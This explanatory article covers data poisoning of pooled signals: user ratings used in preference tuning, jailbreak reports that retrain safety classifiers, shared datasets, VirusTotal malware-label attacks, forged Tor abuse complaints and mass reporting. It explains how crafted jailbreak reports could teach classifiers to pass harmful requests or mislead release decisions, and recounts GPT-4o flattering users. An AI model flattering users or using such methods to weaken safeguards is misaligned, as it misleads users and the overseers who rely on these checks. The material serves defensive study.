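# Poisoning of pooled user feedback and shared AI safety data

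## How does AI safety depend on pooled signals, and what is poisoning?

A pooled signal is information from many separate contributors that someone combines to train or steer a system. AI developers rely on chatbot users' ratings of answers, security researchers' reports of inputs that get past a model's defences, and labelled examples of harmful text published by research groups. They use this material to build safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Data poisoning means supplying false or crafted data so that a system that learns from it will later behave wrongly, and an attacker can attempt it on any pool that accepts contributions from strangers.

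### From a thumbs-down to a changed model

When a ChatGPT user presses the thumbs-down button on an answer, that click can be used in preference tuning, which trains a model to produce more of the answers people rated well and fewer of those they rated badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training steps. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on ideal answers, some written by people and some by other models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and training shifts the model toward the kind that scored higher. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

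The click feeds the last of those. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) diagram a typical design in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict what people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. So a judgement about one conversation can affect answers to questions the rater never asked.

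The effect of these clicks depends on how much weight they get. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changes to memory, and fresher training data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. An earlier company post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Ordinary clicks probably helped change the model for everyone who used it, even though nobody had attacked it.

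When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic stores feedback from its business customers on the same terms. The contributor therefore supplies both the text and its rating. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects privacy but presumably makes it harder to notice that one person sent two hundred ratings, unless someone counts each user's ratings beforehand.

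### From a reported jailbreak to a retrained classifier

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. Because a model's own refusals sometimes fail, developers can add safety classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block unsafe inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built and maintained the classifiers meant to stop Claude Opus 4 from helping with biological weapons. Staff wrote down which uses to prohibit and which to permit, generated synthetic examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them.

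An outside researcher who finds a way past the safeguards can report it to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays for such discoveries. Staff rank the report by severity. A language model then writes many variants of the reported attack, a step Anthropic calls "jailbreak proliferation", and the company trains a classifier on the variants to block similar inputs. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that classifiers can often be adjusted in 1 to 10 days, while fixing a more fundamental weakness may take weeks or months.

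The method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024). In the paper's tests, fine-tuning a classifier this way substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks like those already seen and, to a lesser degree, of unfamiliar ones. It also modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Developers still respond to jailbreaks with new classifiers. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in mid-2026, a new classifier blocked "in over 99% of cases" the technique that had prompted US export controls (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

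In this pool, the contributor supplies the text and the company decides how to classify it. Bounty reports are only one source. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and it runs slower, stronger monitors over past traffic to find attacks that the live classifiers missed. It tells users that it may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. People have to apply to join the bounty programme, but not to post on a forum or start an ordinary chat.

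### From one group's dataset to another group's filter

The third item is a whole dataset. Say a research group collects online comments, pays people to mark the abusive ones, and publishes the result. A company launching a discussion site has no record of past abuse to learn from, so it downloads the dataset and trains its first filter on it. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's products from abuse, recommends this as a way for new products to avoid starting with no protection. He suggests the toxic-comment dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, as one to use.

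The filter has now been trained to reproduce the judgements of labellers the company never met. Another organization may download the same files to test a filter it already has. Peng and colleagues released their benchmark for that sort of reuse, with the attacks, defences and evaluation scripts all open. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also agreed in March 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. Someone who corrupts a dataset before publication controls both texts and labels, and can reach every organization that downloads it without checking.

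### Why developers ask outsiders at all

The attacks a company most needs in its training data are rare, so it has reason to look outside for them, even though writing all the data itself would seem safer. Anthropic invited the public to try to break an early set of classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the defences on the first question and four of them managed all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. In an earlier study, 405 invited participants had spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked across most of the questions and drew out the detail an unguarded model would give. A company's own testers could easily spend months without finding what those four people found. Anthropic set its bounties at $1,500 to $26,000 accordingly.

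Attacks also keep changing. Anthropic expects people to adapt to classifiers as classifiers become common, so last year's jailbreaks are of limited use for understanding this year's. Some failures appear only when a model is in use. Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI ran offline evaluations and a small user trial, and both looked good. It later concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot problems.

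Outside reports are valuable because they are rare, but their rarity also gives each one a lot of influence. If a developer has seen five examples of a new kind of attack, it will build its defence around those five, and a dishonest sixth would affect that defence considerably.

### Poisoning and evasion

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by when they happen. In data poisoning, the adversary controls some of the training data by inserting or modifying examples, and the damage appears once the system has learned from it. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker crafts an input that the trained system misjudges. The system itself is unchanged.

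Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, imagine a spam filter that checks only which words a message contains. A spammer who disguises the words of a sales pitch is practising evasion. In a poisoning attack, the spammer first sends harmless messages made from the same words. If the filter retrains on them before the sales campaign begins, it learns to associate those words with legitimate mail, and the undisguised pitch gets through. The attack fails if the retraining comes too late, and it works less well when the pitch contains words that nearly always indicate spam.

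Jailbreaks can involve either evasion or poisoning. The NIST taxonomy classifies them as direct prompting attacks, a category for generative models, but a jailbreak that gets past a safety classifier works like evasion because the classifier hasn't changed. Crafting a jailbreak report so that the classifier learns something wrong from it is poisoning.

Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Pooled systems give contributors a little of that control by design. The documented cases in Vassilev's taxonomy all involve systems that kept updating on data from the public. One of these systems is Gmail's spam filter, against which Bursztein counted at least four large campaigns between late 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported spam as legitimate mail.

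An attacker may have only partial control over the data. The NIST taxonomy uses the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker chooses the examples but someone else assigns the labels. These attacks generally need more examples to work, though the taxonomy considers them the more realistic threat. A reported jailbreak fits this description fairly well, but a rated conversation doesn't, because the rater also chooses the label.

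### Missing harm and blocking the harmless

A poisoner may want a safeguard to produce false negatives, where it passes harmful items as harmless, or false positives, where it flags harmless items as harmful. Barreno and colleagues give the examples of a virus author who wants viruses to pass the scanner and an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's sales traffic as an intrusion.

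Sources define the technical terms for these aims differently. Barreno and colleagues call an attack that seeks false negatives an integrity attack and one that seeks false positives an availability attack. In the NIST taxonomy, an integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown disrupts other people's access to it. An attack that makes a filter block one chosen sender would be an availability attack under Barreno's definitions and could well be an integrity attack under NIST's. The terms "false negative" and "false positive" avoid this ambiguity.

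False negatives sound like the serious problem and false positives like a nuisance. I̶n̶ practice the nuisance can turn into the other thing.

Users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake complain or leave, and Barreno and colleagues note that people may abandon a security system when they notice it failing. A developer under that pressure can make its classifier less sensitive or switch it off for some uses, which also lets real attacks through.

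Developers already make this trade without pressure from an attacker. Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers with a lower target for false positives than the version it had tested on the public, and warned that the deployed system might be less robust. It also promised to collect users' reports of wrongful blocks and use them to refine the classifiers, so these complaints are a pooled signal too. It is only a short inference that a poisoner could deliberately exploit the pressure to reduce false positives.

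Poisoning attacks also differ in how many inputs they affect. When an attack degrades a system on everything, the damage usually shows up in its ordinary accuracy figures, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attack aimed at a few chosen inputs barely changes those figures, and Vassilev and colleagues describe this kind as notoriously hard to defend against.

### How much poison, and from how many hands

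The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or corrupted. If a classifier trains on 10,000 examples and 100 of them come from the attacker, the rate is 1%.

Jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model writes variants of each reported jailbreak, can multiply an attacker's poisoned examples without raising the poisoning rate. If a developer receives 200 reports, two of them from an attacker, and generates 50 variants of each, the training set has 10,000 examples. If every variant of the two bad reports carries the flaw, 100 of those examples are poisoned, and the rate is still 1%. Mixing in 90,000 clean examples from elsewhere would lower it to 0.1%. Attacks can succeed at low rates. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports attacks on a retrained jailbreak classifier that produced both kinds of error at a poisoning rate of 1%.

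A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature. The attacker must first poison the training data so that the model associates the feature, such as a particular phrase, with a particular response, and must later include the feature in an input. The model will behave normally in tests that don't include the feature.

In a fake-account attack, also called a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent contributors. Limiting each contributor's influence gives an attacker a reason to do this. If 950 honest people and one attacker each get a single vote, the attacker has about 0.1% of the total, but with 50 accounts the share rises to 5%. Bursztein observes that limits on how often each account may act have driven a busy black market in accounts and IP addresses.

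### Safeguards and oversight

Poisoned data can weaken a safeguard, for instance by teaching a classifier to pass a harmful request. It can also mislead oversight, which is the monitoring, evaluation and reporting people use to judge whether AI systems are safe. This can leave the model unchanged but distort what people believe about it, and so affect what they decide to release, fix or ignore.

The same feedback can be used both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training GPT-4o, and it also looked at thumbs data from a small user trial when judging whether an update was ready. Some of its expert testers said that the April 2025 version felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called that the wrong decision. Those users were sincere, but an attacker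 who could fake enough clicks would have had two chances to do harm, first in training and then in the release decision.

Shared datasets are also used for both training and testing. If an organization trains its classifier on a dataset with false labels, the classifier learns the errors. If it only tests on that dataset, the classifier doesn't change, but its score is wrong. If it splits one corrupted dataset into training and test sets, the classifier learns the errors and they are scored as correct answers in the test.

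## How have attackers corrupted shared malware feeds and blocklists?

Antivirus companies began pooling information about attacks long before AI developers did, so they have had more time to learn what a hostile contributor can do. Many of their problems involved VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a file and have dozens of antivirus products scan it.

More than 70 security vendors take part in VirusTotal. Some give it a copy of their scanning engine, and others scan the file on their own servers and return a verdict. In a statement reproduced on the forum MalwareTips, VirusTotal tells people who submit files that it will share them with antivirus vendors. It also forwards malware to the companies whose products missed it. A vendor that judged a file clean can therefore expect to receive a copy and learn that its rivals disagreed.

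The vendor's next steps are mostly automatic. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes how Microsoft's software collects, analyses and classifies samples, then generates a signature, a pattern that the antivirus product will look for on customers' computers. The analysis takes other vendors' verdicts into account. Staff can't examine every file because there is too much malware and each version circulates so briefly.

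### Twenty clean files

By October 2009, a German computer magazine had tested how readily antivirus vendors follow one another's detections. It made a clean file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it, according to Kaspersky analyst Kalkuhl (2010).

Kaspersky then ran a larger version. Its staff created 20 harmless programs, gave ten of them fake detections, and uploaded all 20. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors were flagging the ten. ESET, a competitor that had copied none of the detections, pointed out in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files. Fourteen is therefore a maximum, and it doesn't mean that 14 companies routinely copied Kaspersky.

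The experiment probably harmed nobody, because the blocked files were clean and useless, according to Kaspersky Lab (2015), which gave the samples to journalists to check. Kaspersky's own product also made this sort of mistake. According to Panda Security's *Automated false positives*, in March 2010 it labeled Panda's harmless test file as a specific backdoor program.

Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test without falsely marking any files as malicious. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and explained that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did. The evidence is limited to two files and one executive's recollection more than three years later, but it suggests that an honest error can spread in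 the same way as a planted one.

Johannes Ullrich, who teaches for the security training company SANS, passed on a report of the same problem from an ordinary customer, who had submitted a legitimate desktop-management program to VirusTotal after some products flagged it. Other major vendors then also classified it as malicious, and the customer's own antivirus software began quarantining it.

Vendors had a commercial reason to copy each other's detections. Magazines and laboratories ranked antivirus products by how many samples they caught, and some reviewers took other scanners' verdicts as proof that a sample was malware, so a product could lose marks for correctly passing a clean file. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and an ESET researcher warned that cascading errors seriously bias such comparisons, and that vendors were spending time making sure they detected samples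 that didn't belong in a test set.

### Agreement that isn't independent

Copying is dangerous because people treat the number of engines that flag a file as a measure of confidence. Suppose a researcher calls a file malware once five particular engines flag it, and each engine wrongly flags about 5% of clean files. All five will flag roughly three in ten million clean files if their errors are independent, but one in twenty if they all run the same licensed engine.

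Researchers label files this way. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, USENIX Security conference, 2020) surveyed academic papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their labelling method, 82 used a threshold number of flags, and 50 of those required only one.

The team tested how independent the engines were by having 14,423 Windows programs, all new to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, rescanned daily for more than a year. It then checked which of 65 engines changed their verdicts on the same files at about the same time. Sixteen engines fell into five clusters, and the engines within each cluster behaved nearly identically. In the largest cluster, of six engines, any two gave almost the same sequence of verdicts on about 98% of the files.

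Three of the clusters have an innocent explanation, because each was a pair that shared an owner or a licensed engine. But another cluster grouped two McAfee engines with Microsoft and Cyren, and these are three separate companies.

The team also measured which engines tended to follow others by counting how often one engine changed its verdict within seven days of another making the same change. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure followed many of the others. This timing doesn't prove copying, since two companies may react separately to the same new evidence. The team also looked at whether engines switched to a verdict that another engine had held steadily for a week. This effect was weak overall but stronger for changes from benign to malicious. Malicious verdicts therefore seem to spread somewhat more easily than benign ones, which would help an attacker who wants false positives.

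Engines can also agree because they take the same shortcut, such as treating disguised code as a sign of malware. Zhu and colleagues made 80 disguised versions of two harmless programs, using tools that both malware authors and legitimate companies use to hide how their code works. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these versions, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 clean programs that weren't disguised. An attacker who finds a shortcut like this, or who fools one influential engine, can collect many votes without opening fake accounts.

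### Doctored files, 2012 to 2013

On 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software began treating a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013) write in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. When the company investigated, it found that someone had poisoned its automated systems the day before.

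The attacker took legitimate programs and inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products search for. Between 6 March and 12 April, about 300 of these files reached VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Microsoft had seen none of them in ordinary circulation. Even so, many vendors' systems flagged the files, wrote signatures for them and shared them again.

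Microsoft's automation misclassified the doctored files as disguised malware and generated a signature from the legitimate part of the code. The signature therefore matched the original, unaltered programs on customers' computers. A partner company that had copied a Microsoft signature also produced a false positive.

The attacker controlled only the files. Microsoft's own systems supplied the false labels, so this was close to clean-label poisoning.

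A second wave began on 29 April with about 2,000 junk files. Batchelder and Jia thought the sender was looking for weaknesses in the signatures, hoping that one written for a junk file would also match an unrelated program. Microsoft recorded one near miss. It then searched three months of records for signs that anyone had already used its product in an attack, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

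Two crafted files also turned up in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that rates antivirus products. Vendors had given them to sample-collecting services, which passed them to testers. Andreas Marx of AV-Test found that testers curate their samples but ultimately trust the vendors who supply them. Two files would hardly change a rating, but these had passed every check between an anonymous upload and a professional test. Each vendor that flagged them also made them look more like real malware to the next vendor.

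Microsoft changed its systems to recognise doctored clean files and to match them only exactly. It also asked companies to vouch for the source of the samples they shared, and it stopped its automation from giving "credit" for detections.

*Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, an August 2015 Reuters investigation republished by iTnews, describes similar experiences at other companies. Kaspersky said that in November 2012 an unknown party had manipulated it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Avast found a wide range of doctored network drivers, with duplicates for different language versions. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, remembered waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, ending in early 2013. None of these companies said how many customers were affected. Security executives told Reuters that the total damage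 was hard to assess, because antivirus products produce false positives for many reasons and companies catch many of them early.

### The allegation against Kaspersky

The Reuters investigation mainly claimed that Kaspersky had carried out such attacks itself. Two anonymous former employees said the company had secretly sabotaged rivals for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. They said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software. By their account, staff spent weeks or months working out how competitors' products detected malware. Staff then added bad code to common programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals would flag the originals.

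Kaspersky Lab denied ever running a secret campaign of this kind and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It acknowledged the 2010 experiment, which it had publicized at the time, and said it had been a victim of the later attacks.

The two sources claimed inside knowledge of the operation, and the method they described closely resembles what Microsoft had found. This is weak corroboration, because Microsoft had presented its findings at an industry conference two years earlier. The sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer incident.

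Competitors were sceptical as well. The Register's *I've seen Kaspersky slap his staff with a walrus penis*, a comment piece that casts doubt on the allegation, quotes Liam O'Murchu of Symantec. He said that his company had investigated the attacks and had some suspects, but that Kaspersky wasn't one of them. Sharov also doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals. Avast's chief operating officer and some people at the 2013 conference had suspected malware writers.

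The attacks on Microsoft are well established, but nobody has shown publicly who carried them out. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit. He wanted instead to fix an industry whose "systems were based on trust".

### Ransomware mutants

The US research organization MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, MITRE ATLAS, which has an entry called "VirusTotal Poisoning", dated 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal in a short time.

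The submitter had made all the samples from one original program, using a tool that rewrites code to produce variants. The samples contained equivalent text and had the same creation time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Some of them wouldn't run, but vendors still classified them as the same ransomware.

MITRE's current entry says only that the variants would not always be executable. An earlier version, preserved in a code repository under the title *added VirusTotal case-study*, says that most of them would not run. It also says that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify the family.

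The surge of mutant samples and the labels seem credible, though both rest on McAfee's account. It is much less certain that the samples poisoned any model. MITRE lists no references, names no affected model and gives no measure of damage. It also doesn't know who submitted the samples or why. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description almost word for word and credits the same McAfee team, so it adds no independent support.

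A model trained on hundreds of these near-copies might learn the quirks of one file instead of what the ransomware family has in common. If most of the copies don't run, it would also learn from harmless files. But no one has published evidence that this happened to a particular product.

### From a false label to a trained detector

In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues tested whether false labels on VirusTotal carry over into detectors trained on them, a step that MITRE's entry doesn't document. In their method, AndroVenom, the attacker takes a harmless Android app and adds a tiny file that antivirus engines already recognise as malicious. The file does nothing when the app runs, and it sits in a part of the app that common machine-learning detectors don't analyse. A detector trained on the app therefore receives the features of an ordinary harmless program with the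 label "malware".

The team uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. The service's engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagging each app. To check that the added file was responsible, the team also submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding it. No engine flagged any of those. VirusTotal deleted the 160 altered apps at the team's request.

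The researchers only simulated the poisoning, to avoid further contaminating a public source. They assembled about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained detectors on 80% of the full set. In one set of runs, they relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malware to see how much real malware the detectors would then miss.

In another set of experiments, the researchers tried to make detectors flag one app, TikTok, without changing how they classified other apps. They added as few as five slightly altered versions of TikTok, labelled as malware, to the training data (0.015% of the total). They tested five detectors, which combine three published ways of describing an app (Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan) with different learning methods.

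The table gives results from both sets of runs. A detector's owner chooses how many false alarms to tolerate, and the stricter setting here allows them on 0.1% of harmless apps. The last two columns show how often the detector flagged the genuine TikTok app after training on the five false examples.

| Detector | Malware caught, no poison (0.1% false positives) | Malware caught, 1% poison | Malware caught, 10% poison | TikTok flagged, 0.1% setting | TikTok flagged, 1% setting |
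|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 60% | 80% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 80% | 100% |

The broad attack is less effective than the paper's abstract suggests. At a poisoning rate of 1%, four of the five detectors lost less than four percentage points. The neural network lost almost 12, but its results varied by more than that between random splits of the data. At the looser setting, which allows false positives on 1% of harmless apps, it lost only two points. Serious damage generally required poisoning 5% to 10% of the training set, which at this size means more than 1,600 apps.

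The TikTok result is more worrying. At the looser setting, five poisoned examples were enough to make every detector flag the app as malware in most or all runs, while the share of real malware caught hardly changed. A company that checked only overall accuracy would probably have released the poisoned detector. At the stricter setting, the attack failed completely against two of the five detectors, so its success depends a lot on how the owner tunes the detector.

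The simulation also favored the attacker. The researchers made the TikTok variants by changing the numbers that describe the app, without building or uploading real ones, and they assumed that every false example would enter the training set. Altering an app also invalidates its developer's digital signature, which a careful data collector could check.

A standard defence didn't help much. It compares each training example's label with those of the most similar examples and discards the ones that don't fit. The altered copies of TikTok resembled one another and all carried the same false label, so each made the others look correct. With 100 copies in the training data, the defended detectors still flagged TikTok in at least 90% of runs at the looser setting. Even on clean data, the defence's harsher configuration cut the share of malware that the MaMaDroid detector caught at the stricter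 setting from 58.9% to 12.1%.

### A list of known good files

In 2015, more than a decade before AndroVenom, VirusTotal announced a programme called trusted source to stop false verdicts from spreading. Through it, large software companies share the files in their catalogues. When an engine wrongly flags one of these files, VirusTotal notifies the engine's vendor and leaves the detection out of the total that visitors see. It also tags the file when sending it to other vendors, so that they can ignore the mistake and avoid what VirusTotal called a "snowball effect".

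After one week, with Microsoft as the only participant, vendors had fixed more than 6,000 false positives. There's no reason to think attackers had caused most of them, but the fixes show how many mistakes were already available to copy, and how quickly vendors could correct them once someone with authority over the files pointed them out.

The list protects known files from large companies. It would have helped with the Brother installer if that exact file had been on it. It doesn't protect small developers outside the programme, and an altered app like those in AndroVenom is a new file that no catalogue contains.

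By 2015 security executives were telling Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem. They said this was partly because vendors had become more reluctant to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it and were spending more on weeding out errors. The waves of bad samples reaching AVG had stopped after it set up filters for them.

### Forged complaints against Tor

Blocklists depend on pooled reports too. A company that sees an attack coming from an internet address can report it, and others may then block the address or shut down the machine behind it. In October 2024, someone used this system against Tor, whose traffic passes through volunteer-run relays.

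A computer opens a connection by sending a short request that carries a return address, and on some networks the sender can put in someone else's. The attacker sent requests with the return addresses of Tor relays to machines around the internet, so the relays appeared to be probing those machines for ways in. Automated security systems then sent complaints to the relays' hosting companies. The attacker never needed to receive a reply or break into a relay.

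The complaints began on 20 October, according to the Tor Project blog post *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). They first concerned the servers that maintain Tor's list of relays. In the tor-relays mailing list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, one operator showed that the accusations were false. The operator had blocked all traffic to the supposedly attacked network on 30 October, but a new complaint about attacks on that network still arrived days later. Another operator in the thread received several complaints and then a suspension with no explanation.

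The damage was small. A few relays went offline temporarily, and the Tor Project reported no effect on its users. Volunteers traced the forged traffic with help from the security company GreyNoise and others, and its source went offline on 7 November. Operators had lost time answering accusations, and some still had to get their accounts reinstated. The Tor Project inferred from the pattern that the attacker wanted to get relays onto blocklists. Nobody has identified the attacker, although SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* describes a government that dislikes Tor as a likely candidate.

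Many of the complaints came from one company, WatchDogCyberDefense. It emailed Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who had analysed the attack, to ask for advice, and he described the exchange on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators. The company told him that it looked up the accused address on VirusTotal, "and it shows us it's infected with malware". It was treating one pool of shared data as confirmation of another, but it could not learn from either who had really sent the traffic.

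In *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, Bourdon argued that so many false complaints were harming the internet by reducing trust in abuse reports. He asked hosting companies to send the firm's messages to their spam folders until it understood that return addresses can be forged. SecurityWeek reports that the company then began working on a way to identify forged addresses. In the meantime, a host that took Bourdon's advice would also have missed the company's reports of real attacks.

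## How have attackers abused user reports, ratings and chat?

Someone fooled automated security systems into sending the false complaints against Tor relays. Email services, app stores and social networks collect reports and ratings directly from the public, so an attacker needs only some accounts and the time to submit false feedback.

Describing Google's anti-abuse work in 2018, Bursztein distinguishes two attacks. In "model skewing", contributors teach a filter to accept abuse, aiming for false negatives. In "feedback weaponization", they use reports or ratings against legitimate people and content, aiming for false positives. Bursztein counts both as data poisoning, but weaponization often works without any learning system. For example, a star rating is only an average, and a false complaint can get someone suspended without changing how the platform judges later cases.

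### Spam reported as "not spam"

Gmail users can tell Google that a message isn't spam, and the filter learns from these corrections. Bursztein says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead the filter by marking spam as "not spam", and he counted at least four large campaigns in the winter of 2017–18. The spammers presumably use accounts they control, since only a recipient can correct the label. If a campaign succeeded, the filter would start letting similar spam through to everybody else.

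It isn't publicly known whether any of the four attempts to poison Gmail's filter succeeded. Bursztein doesn't give the number of accounts, the share of training data they supplied or the amount of extra spam that reached inboxes. Kaspersky's staff could measure the damage when they attacked their own filter, as they describe in Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, but outsiders can't do that for Gmail. The count of four also includes only the attempts that Google noticed.

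### One-star reviews

Bursztein's main example of feedback weaponization is a 2017 campaign against CNN's mobile app. CNN had declined to name the person who made an animation of Donald Trump wrestling the network, and critics took its statement as a threat to expose him. On 5 July a user of the message board 4chan called for one-star reviews, and the app received about 2,000 bad reviews within nine hours, according to Marketing Dive.

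The effect differed between app stores, at least at first. Wyrich, in *CNN apps on Android, Apple hit with flood of one-star reviews*, found that one-star reviews overwhelmed the Apple page for the current version of CNN's app, while the Android app still averaged 3.8. The Washington Examiner's *CNN app savaged as 'fake news' by reviewers* reports that the Apple rating fell to one star with only 2,286 reviewers. Digiday's *CNN's mobile app is under siege from Trump supporters* puts the rating at one star in both stores, which is hard to reconcile with Wyrich's figure unless the Android average fell sharply soon afterwards.

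The size of the existing pool probably explains much of the difference. If an app has 300 ratings averaging 4.5, adding 2,000 one-star ratings cuts the average to about 1.5. If it has 50,000 ratings averaging 4.0, the same campaign lowers the average only to about 3.9. Showing ratings for only the latest version of an app makes such attacks easier because the pool is smaller.

People can distort an app's rating without using fake accounts. Digiday's *Conservative trolls are attacking publishers' app store ratings* found that one-star reviews alleging liberal bias made up more than half of the reviews CNN's app received in Apple's store that month. Mic, Quartz and USA Today received similar reviews. Many of the reviewers sincerely disliked CNN. Google worked with CNN's developers to identify spam reviews, but removing only fake accounts would leave most of a campaign like this in place.

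These campaigns can also have unintended effects. In 2020, opponents of Trump left more than 103,000 one-star reviews on his campaign's app and brought its rating down to 1.2. But they had to download the app to review it, so it rose in the store's rankings, according to Fortune's *TikTok teens target the Trump campaign again* (2020). Attackers sometimes boost content they don't support on purpose. Bursztein describes people giving fake likes to innocent content, either to hide their own activity or to get Google to punish the owner for cheating.

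### Mass reporting

Social networks ask users to report posts that break the rules, but people can also use reports to silence an opponent. Meta calls it mass reporting when people work together to get an account or post wrongly removed. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, describes a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. The network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for invented people would have missed many of its members.

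Facebook had already removed a separate Vietnamese group, E47, in July 2021 for mobilising its members to report posts they disliked, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. Viet Tan, an activist group that has itself been a target, links such campaigns to the state. Its *Harmful network targets Vietnamese civil society* cites internal documents in which Facebook expressed medium to high confidence that Vietnamese government and military bodies had directed the campaigns. Hanoi said the accounts Meta removed belonged to "anti-state" elements, a claim that Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* calls false.

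The tactic has also been used outside Vietnam. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes a network tied to Bolivia's government and ruling party that combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures.

Gleicher gives the number of complaints in the Vietnamese case but not the number of accounts or posts that Facebook wrongly removed. Mass reporting has led to frequent suspensions of the page of Viet Tan, one of the targets, according to Global Voices' *How Vietnam's state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023). The attacks therefore probably worked sometimes, though a page owner can't easily tell which complaints caused a suspension. Meta's *Security* gives a running total of more than 200 takedowns since 2017, but this is little help because it combines mass reporting with espionage, influence operations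 and group harassment.

Gmail, the app stores and Facebook share two weaknesses. Almost anyone can open an account and contribute, and enough contributions can have consequences even if nobody has checked that the contributors are honest. Accounts are still easy to obtain in bulk. Meta (2026) reported finding about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that someone was probably storing until they aged. Meta doesn't connect them to mass reporting, but old accounts are useful for attacking any system that distrusts new ones.

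### Who votes on PhishTank

A platform can also ask contributors to check one another before it acts. Anyone could submit a suspicious address to PhishTank, a public list of phishing websites, which trick people into giving away passwords. Registered users could then vote on the address, and PhishTank passed it to security tools only after enough users had confirmed it. *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) examined about 200,000 submissions from February to September 2007.

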